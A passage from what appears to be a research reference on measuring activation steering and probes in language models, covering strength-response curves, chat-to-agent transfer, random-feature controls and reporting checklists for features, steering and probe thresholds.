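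| B | 80 | 20 | 3.8 | 27 | 67 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 6.7 | 27 | 38 |

A and B have the same initial slope, but B's maximum effect is twice as large. B and C look identical at strength 10, but C reaches half its maximum effect at a quarter of the strength B needs to reach half of its own.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same problem in real models. Developers usually choose a steering strength in chat and may then use it in an agent, where the prompt is full of tool descriptions and formatting rules. Pinto measured the curve in both settings. These are the midpoints for four models steered toward refusal:

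| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent midpoint relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

In raw units, Gemma's midpoint moved 72 times as far as the larger Qwen model's, but the relative change is the same. Llama's midpoint moved the other way, though that result is less certain because its confidence interval includes zero if one leaves out the strengths at which the vector no longer separated the two settings better than random directions did.

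Comparing the agent and chat settings at a single strength would have been unreliable, because the result depends on the strength chosen. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect as an agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both have a ratio close to 1 at suitably chosen strengths, even though their midpoints moved in opposite directions.

The plateaus, measured as a share of answers from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.013 between chat and agent. This is weaker evidence of equal efficacy than it seems, because the share can't exceed 1 however strongly the vector acts. Pinto therefore also tracks whether the output is still coherent at each strength.

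Fitting a curve to strengths at which the model's output has become incoherent can give a misleading midpoint. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to nearly 1 at strength 30, then dropped to about 0 at strength 43, where almost none of the output was coherent. The fitted midpoint was 37, which implied that the agent needed 20 units more than the chat model. Measured by where each curve first crosses one half, the agent needed 4 units less than the chat model. Pinto excluded this case.

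Pinto also tested whether a natural unit would line up the midpoints of different models. Across six curves, the largest raw midpoint was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each midpoint by the model's average activation norm reduced that ratio to 22, or to 2.7 without Gemma-3-12B. So dividing by the norm removes much of the difference between models, but an equal share of the norm still doesn't guarantee an equal effect.

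### Equal damage or equal natural size?

Researchers can also match methods by how much they degrade the output instead of by the size of the edit. For example, they can raise each method's strength until fluency has fallen by 10%, then compare the intended effects. AxBench comes close to this by plotting the concept grade against the instruction grade at every strength. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade at any given instruction grade, which is a stronger result than doing best at one selected strength.

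Matching on quality loss suits someone who wants to use a method, because it shows how much control they can get for a given loss. It also allows comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which have no steering vector to measure in standard deviations. But it can rank two directions differently from matching on natural size. Suppose that at 5 standard deviations, direction A raises the target behavior by 30 points and reduces fluency by 10%, while B raises it by 20 points and reduces fluency by 2%. A has the larger effect at equal natural size. But if B reaches a 10% fluency loss only at 12 standard deviations, where it raises the behavior by 45 points, it has the larger effect when the two are matched on fluency loss.

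Both rankings are correct. A has the stronger effect when the edits have equal natural size, which helps someone who wants to know how the model responds to variation of the kind it produces itself. B is the better tool when the edits do equal damage. Matching edits on damage can't show whether leaving the natural range causes damage, since it makes the damage equal by design. Two edits of equal natural size may leave one model fluent and another incoherent, so comparing only their effects is a poor guide to which method to use.

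A paper must also define how it measures the damage an edit does to the model's output. A strength that leaves multiple-choice accuracy intact can still put invented facts into summaries, as earlier experiments showed, and a judge's fluency grade may miss both lost accuracy and invented facts. For edits within the natural range, the damage may be too small to measure, so methods can't be matched on it. Plotting the effect and the damage at every strength lets readers compare methods at equal damage or at equal effect.

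### Subtracting what a random feature would do

Even at a well-matched strength, an effect may be unrelated to the feature's meaning. If researchers steer with one direction and measure the result along another, any overlap between the two automatically shifts the measurement. For example, if the steering direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the measured axis, an edit of 10 units immediately moves the projection by 3 units.

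*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this overlap. They built an axis in Gemma-3-4B by taking its average activations when it answers as a character and subtracting its average activations when it answers as itself. Then they steered with one SAE feature at a time, both up and down, and measured how far apart the two resulting sets of activations were along this axis in later layers.

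They did the same with 40 random SAE features, using edits of the same length. For each later layer, they fitted a line that uses a feature's cosine similarity with the axis to predict the shift, then subtracted this prediction from the tested feature's shift. Suppose random features with a similarity of 0.3 typically produce a shift of 5, with a standard deviation of about 2 around the line. A tested feature with the same similarity and a shift of 11 has an excess of 6, or 3 standard deviations.

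Eleven features that make the text more literary when amplified, and more like an assistant's when suppressed, had excesses of 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations at the layers where their excesses were largest. The upper end of that range is convincing, but the lower end isn't. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one random feature in six would exceed 1.0 at any given layer, and choosing the layer with the largest excess makes that more likely. The paper also reports p-values below one in a million for most layers, but those test whether a feature's excess is consistent over 40 prompts, and a random feature that happens to lie off the line could also pass.

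A second control tests the judge. For each feature, a language model read 72 steered answers in six groups of 12, described the most coherent change it could find, and marked the answers that showed it. A feature passed if the model marked at least 10 answers in each of two or more groups. Danilov and colleagues put 50 random directions per layer through the same procedure, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed at the three layers. Strong enough steering nearly always changes the text somehow, and a judge allowed to name the effect after reading the answers will usually find one.

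The kind of effect was more informative. Most random directions that passed had no consistent effect across the groups. Several of the selected features made the model behave more like an assistant, but none of these random directions did. Claiming a specific effect that the researchers named in advance is therefore much safer than claiming that steering "had an effect".

### A reporting list

The three tables below are this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard. Each item addresses a failure described earlier. The last column fills in each item for the invented examples, using new numbers where the examples had none.

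For a feature:

| Report | Why | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The text searched and how often the feature fires on it | "99th percentile" can mean a strong firing or any firing at all | 100 million tokens of web text without start markers; fires on 1 token in 10,000 |
| The activation, its percentile among firings, and its rarity among all tokens | A percentage of the maximum shrinks as the search grows | 5.0; 99.3rd percentile of firings; exceeded on 1 token in 1.5 million |
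| The length of the decoder vector | Rescaling the SAE changes the activation but not the model | 1 |
| How well the name fits at several activation levels | The Arabic feature's text was 98% Arabic at strong activations and 25% at the weakest | Name checked on ten firings from each tenth of the distribution |

For steering, a reader who has the first three items can convert the strength into most of the units that papers use.

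| Report | Why | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The formula, layers and token positions | "Strength 4" at ten layers adds 40 units | h + 40v at one layer, on every generated token |
| The edit's length and the average norm | A length of 8 is 85% of the norm in one model and 2% in another | 40 and 100 |
| The natural mean, standard deviation and 99.9th percentile along v, and where the edit ends | "0.4 of the norm" can conceal 13 standard deviations | 2, 3 and 14 on generated chat tokens; the average token ends at 42 |
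| Effect and cost at every strength, from zero to past the peak | Pinto's ratio ran from 10 to 0.84 in one model | Both measured at 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 units |
| How many features or directions the researchers tried, and how they chose | Feature choice changed the verdict on SAEs | One direction, fixed before testing |
| Random and unrelated meaningful directions at the same length | Up to 72% of random directions had a "consistent" effect | 40 random SAE features and five other concepts, all at 40 units |

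For a probe:

| Report | Why | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| How token scores become one score | A false-positive rate of 0.1% per token can mean 39% per answer; AxBench's paper describes its passage score both as a maximum and as a mean | The highest token score in each answer |
| The threshold, and the number and source of ordinary examples behind it | 86 prompts can't establish a 1% false-positive rate | 99th percentile of 10,000 independent chat answers |
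| The detection rate at that threshold, beside the AUROC | A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 cases | 90% of 200 targets; AUROC 0.98 |
| False positives for each kind of ordinary input | One threshold flagged 0.7% of coding prompts and 11.5% of security conversations | 0.9% of everyday chats, 4% of security questions |
| How common the target is expected to be | At 1 in 1,000, most alarms are false even for a good probe | 1 in 1,000, so about 8% of alarms are correct |
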